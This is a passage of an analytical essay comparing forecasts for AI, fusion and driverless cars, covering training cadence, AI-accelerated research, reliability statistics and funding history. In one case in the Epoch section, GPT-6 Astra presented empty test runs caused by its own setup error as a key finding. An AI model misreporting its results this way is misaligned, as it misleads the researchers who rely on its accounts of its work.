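OpenAI's loss data cover 13 models in about four years, an average of one every four months. Some probably share a pretraining run, so the gap between wholly new attempts is longer. In a thread, gw estimates a gap of five to six months between OpenAI's March 2026 model and the one behind GPT-6.2, and says outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months.

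The length of each attempt matters because forecasters usually underestimate how many attempts a technology will need. Leaving out three failed attempts makes a forecast 60 years too early if each attempt takes 20 years, but one year too early if each takes four months. The same error about difficulty can therefore produce a far higher slip ratio for fusion than for AI.

Frequent attempts also reveal a bad forecast sooner. After ITER's schedule slipped in 2010, outsiders had no new machine of its size to learn from. In AI, by contrast, Cotra found within two months that her January forecast was too low.

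Speed alone is not enough, though. The National Ignition Facility could fire its laser about once a day and still took more than a decade to ignite a target. Driverless-car companies update their software often, but they need many cars and a long time to learn how each update handles events that happen once in a million miles. A short cycle helps most when each attempt shows whether the last change worked, as it does on a programming task with an automatic check. It helps less when results take months to judge, as they do for a new research direction.

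The time needed to build each new machine delayed fusion, but this problem does not now carry over to AI at anything like the same scale. It could if the next training run needed a data center that took many years to build. Training would then have to wait for construction, as the next step in fusion was waiting for ITER in 1996.

### AI that speeds up AI research

An AI model that can program helps to build the next model, whereas a tokamak doesn't design its successor and a driverless taxi doesn't write the software for the next one. If each AI model speeds up the work on its successor, the doubling time shrinks, and an extrapolation that assumes a constant doubling time gives dates that are too late.

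The most direct public evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, interviewed about 15 people, and had access to internal benchmark scores and data on staffing and computing use. METR's best estimate is that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the findings.

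The estimate relies on Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the ratio fell to 1.4. That might mean Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models.

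METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training is not the cause. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life".

Readers cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and, by METR's account, removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The missing material includes key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic told METR that it wanted to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". It also canceled a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety.

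The redactions don't show that the result is wrong. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models, and disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from the company. But the evidence in the public version supports only a weaker claim than METR's conclusion. From the published numbers alone, a sensible reader would put the acceleration between 1.4 and 2 and would know little about its cause.

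The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, offers an explanation other than AI assistance for Anthropic's recent speedup. The growth rate of OpenAI's scores on Epoch AI's index roughly doubled in 2024, when the company began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. The growth rate of Anthropic's scores also roughly doubled in late 2025. If AI assistance had caused the later speedup, one might expect the industry's leading edge to have sped up twice, to about four times the original pace, but it has not. Each company may have had the same one-time gain at a different time.

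This explanation fits the public scores well, and METR agrees that causes other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. But METR saw Anthropic's internal data on reinforcement learning and still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. Most of the evidence that would decide between the two explanations is in the material Anthropic removed.

Other measurements point to a real speed-up of uncertain size:

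- METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a training script run faster. METR assigned them at random to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8. This compares two models on a single task, so it gives no figure for AI against no AI.
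- Anthropic reports that its staff merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. METR researcher Thomas Kwa argues that, on standard economic assumptions, this implies that individual researchers are more than twice as productive. Some of his colleagues disagree.
- In a July 2026 note, METR (2026) lists self-reported productivity gains of about 2 and about 4 times from two reports, and adds that both reports urge readers to treat the figures very cautiously.

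One objection to Kwa's argument, and to every claim of this kind, is that code is only one part of research. If researchers had spent half their time on code and half on other work, and needed both in fixed proportion, infinitely fast coding could at most double their output, including the amount of code. But the amount of code rose eightfold, so the proportions can't be fixed. Researchers may be getting more out of each hour of other work, or they may be merging code they once wouldn't have thought worth writing.

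The same reasoning gives a general formula, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (share left unchanged + share sped up ÷ its speed-up)

If AI makes 80% of research work ten times faster and the rest stays the same, research overall goes 1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6, times faster. (This 80% is a share of the work, whereas METR's 80% is AI's share of the acceleration.) Even if the 80% took no time, research would go only five times faster, because the remaining fifth would take as long as before.

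Limited computing power is the main reason to think that much of the work will stay slow. Researchers test their ideas by training models, and writing the code faster with AI doesn't shorten a training run. If waiting for experiments takes up 40% of a project and AI makes everything else ten times faster, the whole project goes only about 2.2 times faster. Faster research also speeds up only part of overall progress, because some progress comes from using more computing power. If half comes from each, making research 3.6 times faster makes overall progress about 2.3 times faster.

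However, the slow share may shrink, because AI can help researchers choose better experiments, learn more from small ones and find training methods that need less computing. METR found no bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors with little human help). But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so the published report does not explain how METR reached that view.

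Even if METR is right about the doubling, we can't infer from it how high the ceiling on research speed is. If 40% of the work can't go faster, the ceiling is 2.5 times the old pace, and research doubles its pace once AI makes the other 60% six times faster. If only 10% can't go faster, the ceiling is 10 times the old pace, and research doubles its pace once AI makes the other 90% 2.25 times faster. An outsider who saw only the doubling could not tell these cases apart, although further acceleration would soon end in the first and could continue for years in the second.

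Forecasts of when AI will take over AI research differ accordingly. A simple model that Kwa published in February 2026 puts 99% automation at about 2032. Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz in November, extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data and projected near-full automation as early as the end of 2027.

Even a speedup with a low ceiling would shorten forecasts made at the old pace. A capability milestone ten years away at that pace would be four years away at 2.5 times the pace. Such a forecast would lengthen only if progress slowed below its old rate, as progress in fusion's triple product did when nobody built the next machine.

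## Rare events and reliability

AI companies can try again every few months, but the developers of driverless cars found that frequent attempts help less once the remaining failures are rare. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, rode around Palo Alto in about 2014 in a car from the project that became Waymo. He told Dwarkesh Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that the drive was perfect and that he thought at the time the technology was very close.

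### What a perfect ride proves

If the ride covered 10 miles, a car that makes a serious mistake every 1,000 miles would have a 99% chance of completing it without one. Patel's figure in the interview for human drivers is one mistake about every 400,000 miles, and a car that good would have a better than 99.99% chance. A perfect ride is therefore only about 1.01 times as likely in the safer car, so someone who thought the two cars equally likely before the ride should still think them about equally likely afterwards.

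The lower the failure rate, the longer the run of successes needed to rule it out. If a system fails on a share p of its attempts, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% at about n = 3 ÷ p. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% at 95% confidence therefore takes about 300 attempts without a failure, and ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about three million.

### The 275 million miles

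Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, applied this reasoning to deaths. Both worked at RAND, a US research institute. Americans drive about three trillion miles a year, and in 2013 there were about 1.09 deaths for every 100 million of those miles, or 0.0000000109 per mile. If a driverless car had exactly that rate, its chance of going n miles without a death would be:

chance of no deaths = (1 − 0.0000000109)^n

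To claim with 95% confidence that the car is no worse than human drivers, a tester needs a run that a car at the human rate would manage only 5% of the time. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives:

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 3.0 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance, according to the RAND report, which Smith (2018) quotes in *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian*, a message to a system safety mailing list.

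Driverless Future, a website about self-driving cars, argues that RAND should have counted fatal crashes instead of deaths, since one crash can kill several people and the number killed depends on more than the driver. In the year it uses, there were 32,166 fatal crashes and 35,091 deaths. The objection is fair, but counting fatal crashes raises the required mileage from 275 million to about 300 million, because the human fatal-crash rate is about 8% lower than the death rate.

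The figure also assumes that nobody dies during the test. If one person dies, the same reasoning requires about 435 million miles, and if two die, about 578 million. Deaths in crashes caused by another driver also count, unless the tester excludes such crashes from both the test and the human record.

RAND estimated that showing a car is 20% safer than human drivers would take 5 billion miles, 18 times as far. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and a car 20% safer would cause about 43. Chance alone typically moves a count of 43 up or down by about 6.6, its square root. The gap of 11 deaths is about 1.645 times that, the usual threshold for 95% confidence. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticizes RAND, Mobileye and Volvo for using the bell curve in such calculations, because it is inaccurate when there are few crashes, and proposes a method for records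 of zero to ten fatal crashes. The bell curve is a reasonable approximation at 43 deaths, so the criticism hardly changes the 5 billion figure and matters more for a company's first few fatal crashes.

In 2016 no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles, so Kalra and Paddock's result meant that nobody could prove a car safe by test-driving it before launch. Waymo's fleet is now large enough to collect the evidence while carrying passengers. If its cars elsewhere drove as much as those in California did in the third quarter of 2026, the whole fleet would cover 275 million miles in just under five quarters.

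### The long tail

Driving stays hard because the remaining risk is spread over many kinds of rare event. Engineers call this the long tail. In a simple example, a car's most common fault causes 1,000 failures per million miles, its second most common a quarter as many, and its third a ninth, so that fault number n causes 1,000 ÷ n² failures. The engineers fix the faults in order, starting with the most common.

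| Faults fixed | Failures left per million miles | Miles between failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,645 | about 600 |
| 1 | 645 | about 1,550 |
| 10 | 95 | about 10,500 |
| 100 | 10 | about 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 | about 1 million |

The first fix removes 1,000 failures per million miles, and the hundredth removes 0.1. To match a person's 400,000 miles between mistakes, engineers would have to fix about 400 faults. The 400th occurs once in 160 million miles, so Waymo's California fleet, at its present pace, would take more than a year to encounter it once. Engineers can also create situations in simulation, but mostly ones that somebody has already thought of.

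Karpathy describes the same difficulty as a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, one that works 99% of the time has two, and he says "every single nine is the same amount of work". He estimates Tesla gained two or three nines in his five years there, or roughly one every two years, and says more remain.

His rule implies faster progress than the table, in which each extra nine takes ten times as many fixes as the one before. The rule holds if each piece of work removes the same share of the remaining risk. If every fix removed 10%, for example, 22 fixes would always add a nine. That could happen if engineers train a better general model that handles many odd situations at once, but it is less likely if they patch faults one by one. The Technium, a technology blog, attributes the equal-work idea to "workplace folklore", and Karpathy wasn't sure how many nines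 Tesla had covered. The rule is useful as a rough guide, but forecasters shouldn't treat it as a measured rate.

### Waymo's record on the road

Waymo handles some rare situations by having people help its cars remotely. Hubbard reports that its cars in California made 161,824 remote assistance stops in the third quarter of 2026, or 4.9 per 1,000 miles, the same rate as in the previous quarter. That is about one stop every 200 miles and four per 100 rides. Karpathy thinks such help makes driverless cars look more finished than they are, because a company has moved the person "to somewhere where you can't see them", though he adds that he doesn't know how Waymo's system works.

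The stops came at about 73 an hour. If each took five minutes, only about six people would have been busy on average, for a fleet of more than 2,000 cars. On that assumption, Waymo has replaced most of the driving labor, even though its cars still need human help.

An average is a poor guide when many cars need help at the same time. On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a person that it is safe to go. The company said afterwards that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that so many requests came in at once that a backlog formed. Some cars waited in the road and added to the congestion, and Waymo suspended the service. No single car had an unusual problem, but the reliability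 formulas above assume that failures are independent, which is not true when a blackout affects a whole fleet.

The construction-zone errors that led to California's freeway ban exposed a different weakness. Roadworks are common, but each site has its own arrangement of cones, signs and workers, so a car can pass many of them correctly and misread the next. A single entry on a list of faults, such as "construction zones", may therefore cover hundreds of separate problems.

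Waymo's crash record is nonetheless much better than human drivers'. Its researchers compared its first 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with human driving in the same cities. They found 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injury and 92% fewer that injured a pedestrian. Waymo chose the cities and did the analysis, and the miles date from before it offered freeway rides to the public. But modest errors in the human crash rates could not explain differences this large.

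The comparison can't settle whether the cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. At the national rate, human drivers would have caused about 0.6 deaths over 56.7 million miles, so a car only as safe as they are would have had a 54% chance of causing none. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, at 77 per 100 million miles in 2013, so a far shorter record can provide evidence about injury rates. About 4 million miles without an injury could show that a car was no worse than human drivers on injuries.

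Minor collisions have been falling too. Waymo reported 201 in California in the third quarter, counting any contact, as the state requires. That was 6.0 per million miles, down from about 10 in the second quarter and the lowest rate in seven quarters of data. At that rate, the cars stopped for remote help about 800 times as often as they were in a collision. Someone who judged them by how often they need help would think them unreliable, even though their collision rate would suggest they are good drivers.

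### Errors over long tasks

Long AI tasks also have a reliability problem, because one early mistake can ruin everything that follows. If an AI agent gets each step right with probability p, and any mistake spoils the result, its chance of completing n steps is p^n. At 99% per step, it completes a 100-step task 37% of the time. At 99.9% it succeeds 90% of the time, and at 99.99% it succeeds 99% of the time. Each additional nine lets the agent take on tasks ten times as long at the same success rate, so growth in time horizons also comes partly from adding nines.

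The formula is too harsh if the agent can notice its mistakes and undo them. What matters then is the rate of uncaught errors:

uncaught errors per step = errors per step × share the agent misses

An agent that errs on 1% of steps but catches 90% of its errors does as well on a 100-step task as one that errs on 0.1% of steps and catches none. Catching more errors can therefore improve reliability as much as making fewer. Error-catching is harder to measure, though, because most benchmarks record only whether the final answer was right.

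### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistently AI models answer easy questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Its 544 questions come in 136 families of four, and the questions in a family test the same skill with different names, wording or images. The researchers ran 18 models on every question six times, then calculated each model's chance of getting all four questions in a family right on four tries each, or 16 correct answers in all.

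The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their chance of answering a question correctly on all 16 tries averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Their chance of answering correctly at least once in 16 tries was 100%, so a demonstration in which the presenter can try again would not reveal this inconsistency.

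These numbers don't estimate how reliable models are in everyday use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model in a test panel had got wrong. People correctly answered 91% of the original questions, one per family, on a single attempt, after the researchers had dropped every question that fewer than three of four people solved. The researchers didn't ask people to answer 16 times, so there is no human figure to compare with the 86%.

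The pattern of a model's failures is more useful than its headline accuracy. A model that was right 97.8% of the time, with errors scattered at random, would get 16 answers in a row right 70% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra had that accuracy but got 16 in a row right 92.4% of the time, because it failed a few questions nearly every time and hardly ever failed the rest. For that model, p^n overstates how fast errors accumulate when it repeats the same job. Retrying wouldn't fix the errors it does make, though a user could learn to expect them.

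However, a user could not easily predict these failures. Among the 12 best models, failing one question was a poor predictor of failing the other three in the family. Gemini 4 Carbon's 80.5% was close to the 77.4% expected if its failures were unrelated. Kelly and colleagues also found models that gave the textbook answer to a famous riddle after someone had changed its key detail. Like a driverless car in a construction zone, these models recognize the kind of situation but miss what is different about this one.

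Models from different companies often fail the same question. Of four versions of one spatial reasoning question, 15 of the 18 models failed the same one while nearly always answering the other three correctly. On questions like these, having one company's model check another's would catch fewer errors than you would expect from their separate error rates.

About 73% of wrong answers came from misreading images. Letting a model reason for longer helped much more with text and mathematics than with images. Cutting Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low reduced its consistency by 42 percentage points on mathematical and algorithmic questions and by 3 on vision questions. Forecasters therefore have much more evidence that extra computing will improve reliability in written work than in work that depends on seeing.

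Reliability on this test is also improving quickly. GPT-6 Astra failed to give 16 correct answers 16.6% of the time, compared with 7.6% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 failed 50.3% of the time, compared with 26.3% for Fable 5.2. Each newer version cut the failure rate by about half, a gain of roughly a third of a nine of reliability.

### Epoch AI's own work

The exam covers mistakes on easy questions. Epoch AI tested models on harder tasks that its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standard it applies to people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models in an October round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of their work if an employee had submitted it.

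One failure would have been dangerous in unsupervised research. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented those empty runs as a key finding about what the models could do. An experienced researcher might make the first mistake, but would probably have investigated so many blank answers before drawing a conclusion.

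*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) reports that none of the six models Epoch tested in November, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met its employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's benchmark index. But two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a bad sign for plans that rely on them to catch their own errors.

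These failures are too common to count as rare events. On work that calls for judgment, the models are still less than 90% reliable. Epoch had already dropped basic chart-making from its October test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step, so a task can go from test question to daily use without near-perfect reliability if a person quickly checks the result.

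Paid freelance work shows a similar pattern, but with faster progress. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real projects, from architecture to video, and measures how often their work is as good as a paid professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects when the index began, and Anthropic's Fable 5 met it on 15.8% by mid-2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

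### Is driving unusually unforgiving?

Paul Christiano, who lost the bets on robotaxis, doubts that reliability will hold back other work as much as it held back cars. He argued in 2023 that driving depends unusually heavily on vigilance. Most driving is easy, but drivers must avoid mistakes in the rare moments that matter and have no chance to check their work, whereas programmers can write tests and reconsider. He called it "probably overindexing on a single example" to conclude from cars that reliability will be a bottleneck everywhere.

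Karpathy agrees that many jobs lack the high stakes of driving, but thinks serious software has them. A bug in a program written for fun does little harm, whereas a bug in a company's live system can leak the personal data of millions of people. He considers general software engineering harder than driving in one respect, because it involves thousands of tasks rather than one.

Patel argued in support of Karpathy that people have a driving accident about every seven years, and that an AI that made one catastrophic coding error per seven years of human-equivalent work would make it much sooner because it works so fast. A thousand copies at human speed would produce one every two and a half days. But a company with a thousand equally careful programmers would have the same problem, and large software companies live with it, so the argument is weaker than it seems. It becomes stronger if the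 copies all make the same mistake at once, as Waymo's cars all needed help during the blackout. A thousand copies of one model could all misread a specification in the same way at the same time, which would rarely happen with a thousand programmers.

Christiano agrees that the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" is much bigger than academic benchmarks imply, and he thinks this applies across machine learning. The two men disagree about how well a system must perform to be good enough for most jobs.

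How reliable an AI must be depends partly on whether anyone can check its results before they matter. Suppose an AI finds a correct proof on 1% of its tries, and a computer program verifies each one. In 300 tries it has a 95% chance of finding at least one correct proof, and the 297 or so failures waste only computing time. Now suppose an AI acting in the world makes a serious error on 1% of its actions. In 300 actions it has a 95% chance of making at least one. Without a check, an AI that succeeds 99% of the time can therefore be dangerous, even though one that fails 99% of the time is useful for finding proofs that a program can verify. The program can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that the theorem is the one people wanted.

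The other part is the cost of an error. An AI that nobody checks pays for itself only when its error rate is below a threshold:

break-even error rate = money saved per task ÷ cost of an error

If an AI saves $5 on each routine email and a bad one costs $50 to fix, the company can tolerate one bad email in ten. If it saves $500 on a software update and a serious fault costs $5 million, the company can tolerate one serious fault in 10,000 updates, which requires 99.99% reliability. By the same arithmetic, a driverless taxi that saves $10 in wages per ride could bear one death per million rides if a death counts as a loss of $10 million. But Waymo's rides in California average 4.25 miles, and at the national rate human drivers cause about one death per 20 million rides of that length. The public would not accept a taxi that killed 20 times as many people, so driverless taxis need to be more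 reliable than a cost calculation would require.

Software falls between these cases. Tests catch many errors, which supports Christiano's view, but project maintainers would reject many AI-written changes that pass them. Security flaws are especially hard to test for, because a program can do everything its author asked and still have one. Christiano seems right about most of the code that programmers write, which somebody reviews before it runs and can usually undo, but Karpathy seems right about changes that go straight into systems holding money or private data.

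Companies can use a less reliable system if they keep a person available to help, as Waymo does. The system must then be able to detect when it needs help. A Waymo car stops and requests help, whereas the models in Humanity's First Exam declined to answer in only about 4% of their wrong responses. Anthropic's models expressed some doubt in 39% of the cases they got wrong, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. Kelly and colleagues did not record how often models express doubt when they are right, so it isn't clear that expressed doubt would be a useful signal to call a person.

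### The carry-over test

Rare failures clearly delayed driverless cars. They haven't yet delayed fusion, because no fusion plant has run long enough to have them. AI has the same problem as cars. It fails often at work that needs judgment and less often at easy tasks. The answer to the first two questions of the test is therefore yes for cars.

How much a long tail of rare events delays a milestone depends on what the milestone requires. The delay is small if a single verified success is enough, as with a proof or a faster piece of code. It can be years if AI must work without review where errors can do serious harm, as in running a hospital ward or moving a company's money.

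Forecasts of automated AI research cover some tasks where errors are easy to catch and others where they are not. A researcher can check a training script by timing it, and a failed run wastes only computing power, so an AI that fails often can still be useful. Researchers have no such check on the choice of what to study next. GPT-6 Astra mistook empty runs for a discovery, an error that could have sent a research team in the wrong direction for months.

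## Funding cycles

Engineers can keep removing rare failures only while somebody pays them. The US government cut its fusion budget through the 1980s and 1990s, and most of the large companies developing driverless cars gave up between 2020 and 2024. A forecast that assumes steady funding gives too early a date if funding falls.

### The 1976 fusion plan

The clearest conditional forecast for either technology is *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976), from the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), which ran US energy research until the Department of Energy replaced it. The plan describes five programs, called Logics, each with its own pace of spending, and gives no single date for a demonstration reactor. Such a reactor would show utilities that fusion could supply power reliably at a competitive price.

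Logic I, which people now call "fusion never", would have funded research at a steady level. The planners warned that at this pace "a practical fusion power system might never be built". The table gives costs in billions of 1978 dollars, counted from fiscal year 1978.

| Program | Pace | Demonstration reactor | Total cost | Cost up to 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic I | Steady research | No date | Not given | Not given |
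| Logic II | Moderate growth; new projects wait for funds | 2005 | 16.2 | 5.8 |
| Logic III | Aggressive | 1998 | 15.5 | 8.9 |
| Logic IV | Accelerated | 1993 | 14.8 | 11.9 |
| Logic V | As fast as practical | 1990 | 20.1 | 20.1 |
| Actual spending | | None built | | 3.5 |

From Logic II to Logic IV, the total cost falls as the pace rises, because a shorter program has fewer years of salaries and running costs. Logic V costs more because it would have built several kinds of machine at once. On these figures, a government that intended to finish the program would have saved money by moving faster.

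*OFES and DP Budgets for Fusion, 1953-2002*, a table kept by the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, shows that the United States spent $332 million on magnetic fusion in 1978 and $327 million in 1979, after conversion to 1978 dollars. Both figures are slightly more than Logic II called for, so the popular claim that the United States never spent as much as "fusion never" is wrong about those two years. Spending fell below Logic II in 1980, and by 1990 the program received $173 million when Logic II called for $613 million. From 1978 to 2000 the government spent $4.8 billion, about a third of the cost of the cheapest program that had a date.

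*Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program* (Rowberg, 2000), a Congressional Research Service history, describes how Congress tried to speed up the fusion program. A 1980 law set 2000 as the target for a demonstration reactor, but Congress never appropriated the money that the law authorized. The Department of Energy had estimated in 1979 that a reactor by 1995 would cost $12.1 billion and one by 2000 would cost $11.9 billion. But the faster schedule needed more than $1 billion a year, while the slower one peaked at $700 million. Rowberg thinks the high annual cost was probably the main reason officials did not pursue the faster schedule.

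Ten years later, Baldwin, Brolin and colleagues (1990) said in *A Plan for the Development of Magnetic Fusion Energy* that a demonstration reactor could run in 2020 if annual budgets rose to about $600 million by the mid-1990s, in 1990 dollars. In those dollars, the program got about $305 million in 1995 and, after Congress cut its budget, $204 million in 1996.

### Was fusion N dollars away?

Many fusion researchers conclude that reaching fusion required a fixed amount of funding rather than a fixed number of years. Carlos Paz-Soldan, who directs Columbia University's fusion center, agrees in *Why Fusion was Always 30 Years Away*. He writes that governments funded the field at a "sub-critical" level for much of its history, and that its budgets roughly followed the price of oil.

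The timing of progress supports him. Baldwin and colleagues credit the gains of the 1980s to machines that the government began building when funding was at its peak. Congress approved Princeton's Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor in the mid-1970s, and the United States started no major new machine after 1983, according to Rowberg. Earlier funding therefore kept the triple product rising for more than a decade after budgets stopped growing, and progress stalled once the last of the machines it paid for had produced its best results.

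Federal spending on all energy technology fell by nearly 80% between 1978 and 1998, according to Visualizing Energy's *Is U.S. Department of Energy spending aligned with the nation's needs?* Magnetic fusion funding fell by 68% over the same period, so disappointment with fusion was not the only reason for its cuts.

The 1976 planners expected the reactor's date to depend on physics as well as funding. Their Logic III schedule gave 1998 if experiments on tokamaks went as expected, 1995 if they went well, and 2005 if they went badly. If results in 1979 were poor, the schedule set no date and called for a reassessment in 1982. Experimental results could therefore move the date by ten years under a single spending policy, nearly as much as the 12 years between Logic II and Logic IV.

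The planners also listed 21 areas in which a reactor would need proven solutions, including materials, tritium handling and plant maintenance. They charted each one from early tests to full-scale prototypes in time for 1998, but nobody knew whether the problems could be solved on that schedule. *Congress Set to Finalize Science Budgets Rejecting Trump Cuts* (Zhang, 2026) reports that a January 2026 spending bill encouraged the Department of Energy to start designing a large neutron source for testing reactor materials. The 1976 planners had assumed that such facilities would be running by the 1980s. Their absence shows how little was spent, and also how much of the necessary evidence was missing.

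Projects that were funded are a better test. The federal budget for inertial fusion, the approach that uses lasers, rose from $177 million in 1995 to $508 million in 1999, unadjusted for inflation, while Livermore was building the National Ignition Facility. Livermore completed the laser but reached ignition ten years late. ITER's member governments have funded it since 2006, and its planned start has slipped from 2016 to 2034.

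The funding argument also covers only US spending. ERDA put the US share of world fusion research at about a third. Europe, Japan and the Soviet Union also had large programs, and none of them built a demonstration reactor either. In an article written before the 2022 laser result, Harvard's Belfer Center put worldwide spending over nearly seventy years at "many tens of billions of dollars". That is in the same range as the plan's total of roughly $60 billion at today's prices. But many countries spent the money over many decades on separate machines, not on the concentrated effort the planners had in mind.

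Building a demonstration reactor would not have guaranteed customers. *Fusion Research*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, judged tokamaks by criteria that the US utilities' research institute drew up in 1994, including simple regulation and public acceptance. It predicted that tokamak power would "almost certainly be a commercial failure".

The funding shortfall is enough to explain why no demonstration reactor was running by 2005, but it does not show that a fully funded program would have met its date. Logic III allowed 22 years from 1976. If it had taken twice as long, which is proportionally a smaller delay than the National Ignition Facility's, the reactor would have started in 2020.

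Delay also led to budget cuts. In 1984 Energy Department officials were telling Congress that practical fusion was 40 to 50 years off. The program's budget dropped steeply over the next three years, and by the end of the decade Congress had stopped naming target dates. Rowberg thinks the prospect of paying for another 40 or 50 years was a major reason Congress turned the program towards basic science.

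### The driverless-car retreat

Investment in driverless cars peaked around 2021. That January, investors valued General Motors' subsidiary Cruise at $30 billion. Uber had already handed its self-driving unit to the startup Aurora in December 2020 and invested $400 million in Aurora as part of the deal. In October 2022 Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI, which was developing their driving system, and Ford wrote off $2.7 billion. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxis in December 2024, a year after the accident in San Francisco. It had spent more than $10 billion.

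Waymo survived because Alphabet, Google's parent company, kept paying. Waymo first raised outside money in 2020, about $3 billion, and added $2.5 billion during the 2021 boom. After several rivals had closed, it raised $5.6 billion in 2024 and $16 billion in February 2026, at a valuation of $126 billion. Continued support depends on profit, and Brooks expects the rate of human intervention to determine whether Waymo is profitable.

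In most of these cases the companies missed their dates before they withdrew the money, so the retreat was mainly a response to delay. Ford had promised its taxis for 2021 and closed Argo in 2022. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, explained that profitable, fully autonomous cars at scale were still a long way off. General Motors had promised a service for 2019 and kept paying for the work for five more years.

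Waymo, the industry's leader, never ran out of money, yet it took almost four years to get from Phoenix's suburbs to a service open to everyone in San Francisco. A shortage of funds therefore cannot explain its slow pace. The funding retreat probably slowed the spread of driverless taxis by removing competitors. If Cruise had recovered and regulators had let it back on the road, its eight or so cities might have brought the total to ten a year or two before February 2026.

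In fusion, by contrast, the US government cut the budget before anyone had built the machines that would have tested the 1976 dates, so the cuts caused part of the delay.

### The fusion revival

Fusion is getting more private money than ever. Companies raised $4.48 billion in the year to July 2026 and $14.24 billion over six years (World Nuclear News, *Fusion industry raised USD4.5 billion in past year, report says*, 2026). The annual figure was 69% higher than a year earlier (Marshall, *Fusion investments surge 69 percent as first company goes public*, 2026). Four companies, led by Commonwealth Fusion Systems with $863 million, raised about half of the $4.48 billion.

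Governments still provide most fusion funding. *Global Fusion Energy Trends* (2026), published by Fusion for Energy, the EU body that manages Europe's share of ITER, counts about €20.35 billion of public and private money in China, the EU, Japan, the UK and the US between 2022 and 2025. About 78% was public. That share would fall to about 60% if the €3.73 billion of Chinese state money that went to state-controlled companies were counted as private.

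US government funding for fusion has not returned to its 1977 level. In its *FY 2026 Fusion Energy Sciences Budget Request*, the Department of Energy asked for about $745 million, $45 million less than the year before, but Congress provided slightly more than the previous year's amount. After inflation, the amount Congress provided is roughly 60% of what the magnetic fusion program received in 1977.

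The new money is also small beside what the companies say they need. World Nuclear News' *Access to funding remains a major issue for fusion, says industry report* reports that in 2025 they estimated they would need another $77 billion in total to bring their first pilot plants online, with a median of $700 million each. The survey's organizers cautioned that some companies will merge or fail, so the industry should need less. Even so, six years of private investment is less than a quarter of the 1976 program's cost at today's prices, and it has been split among dozens of companies with different designs. Their dates in the 2030s therefore also depend on funding, although the companies rarely say so.

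### Who pays for AI

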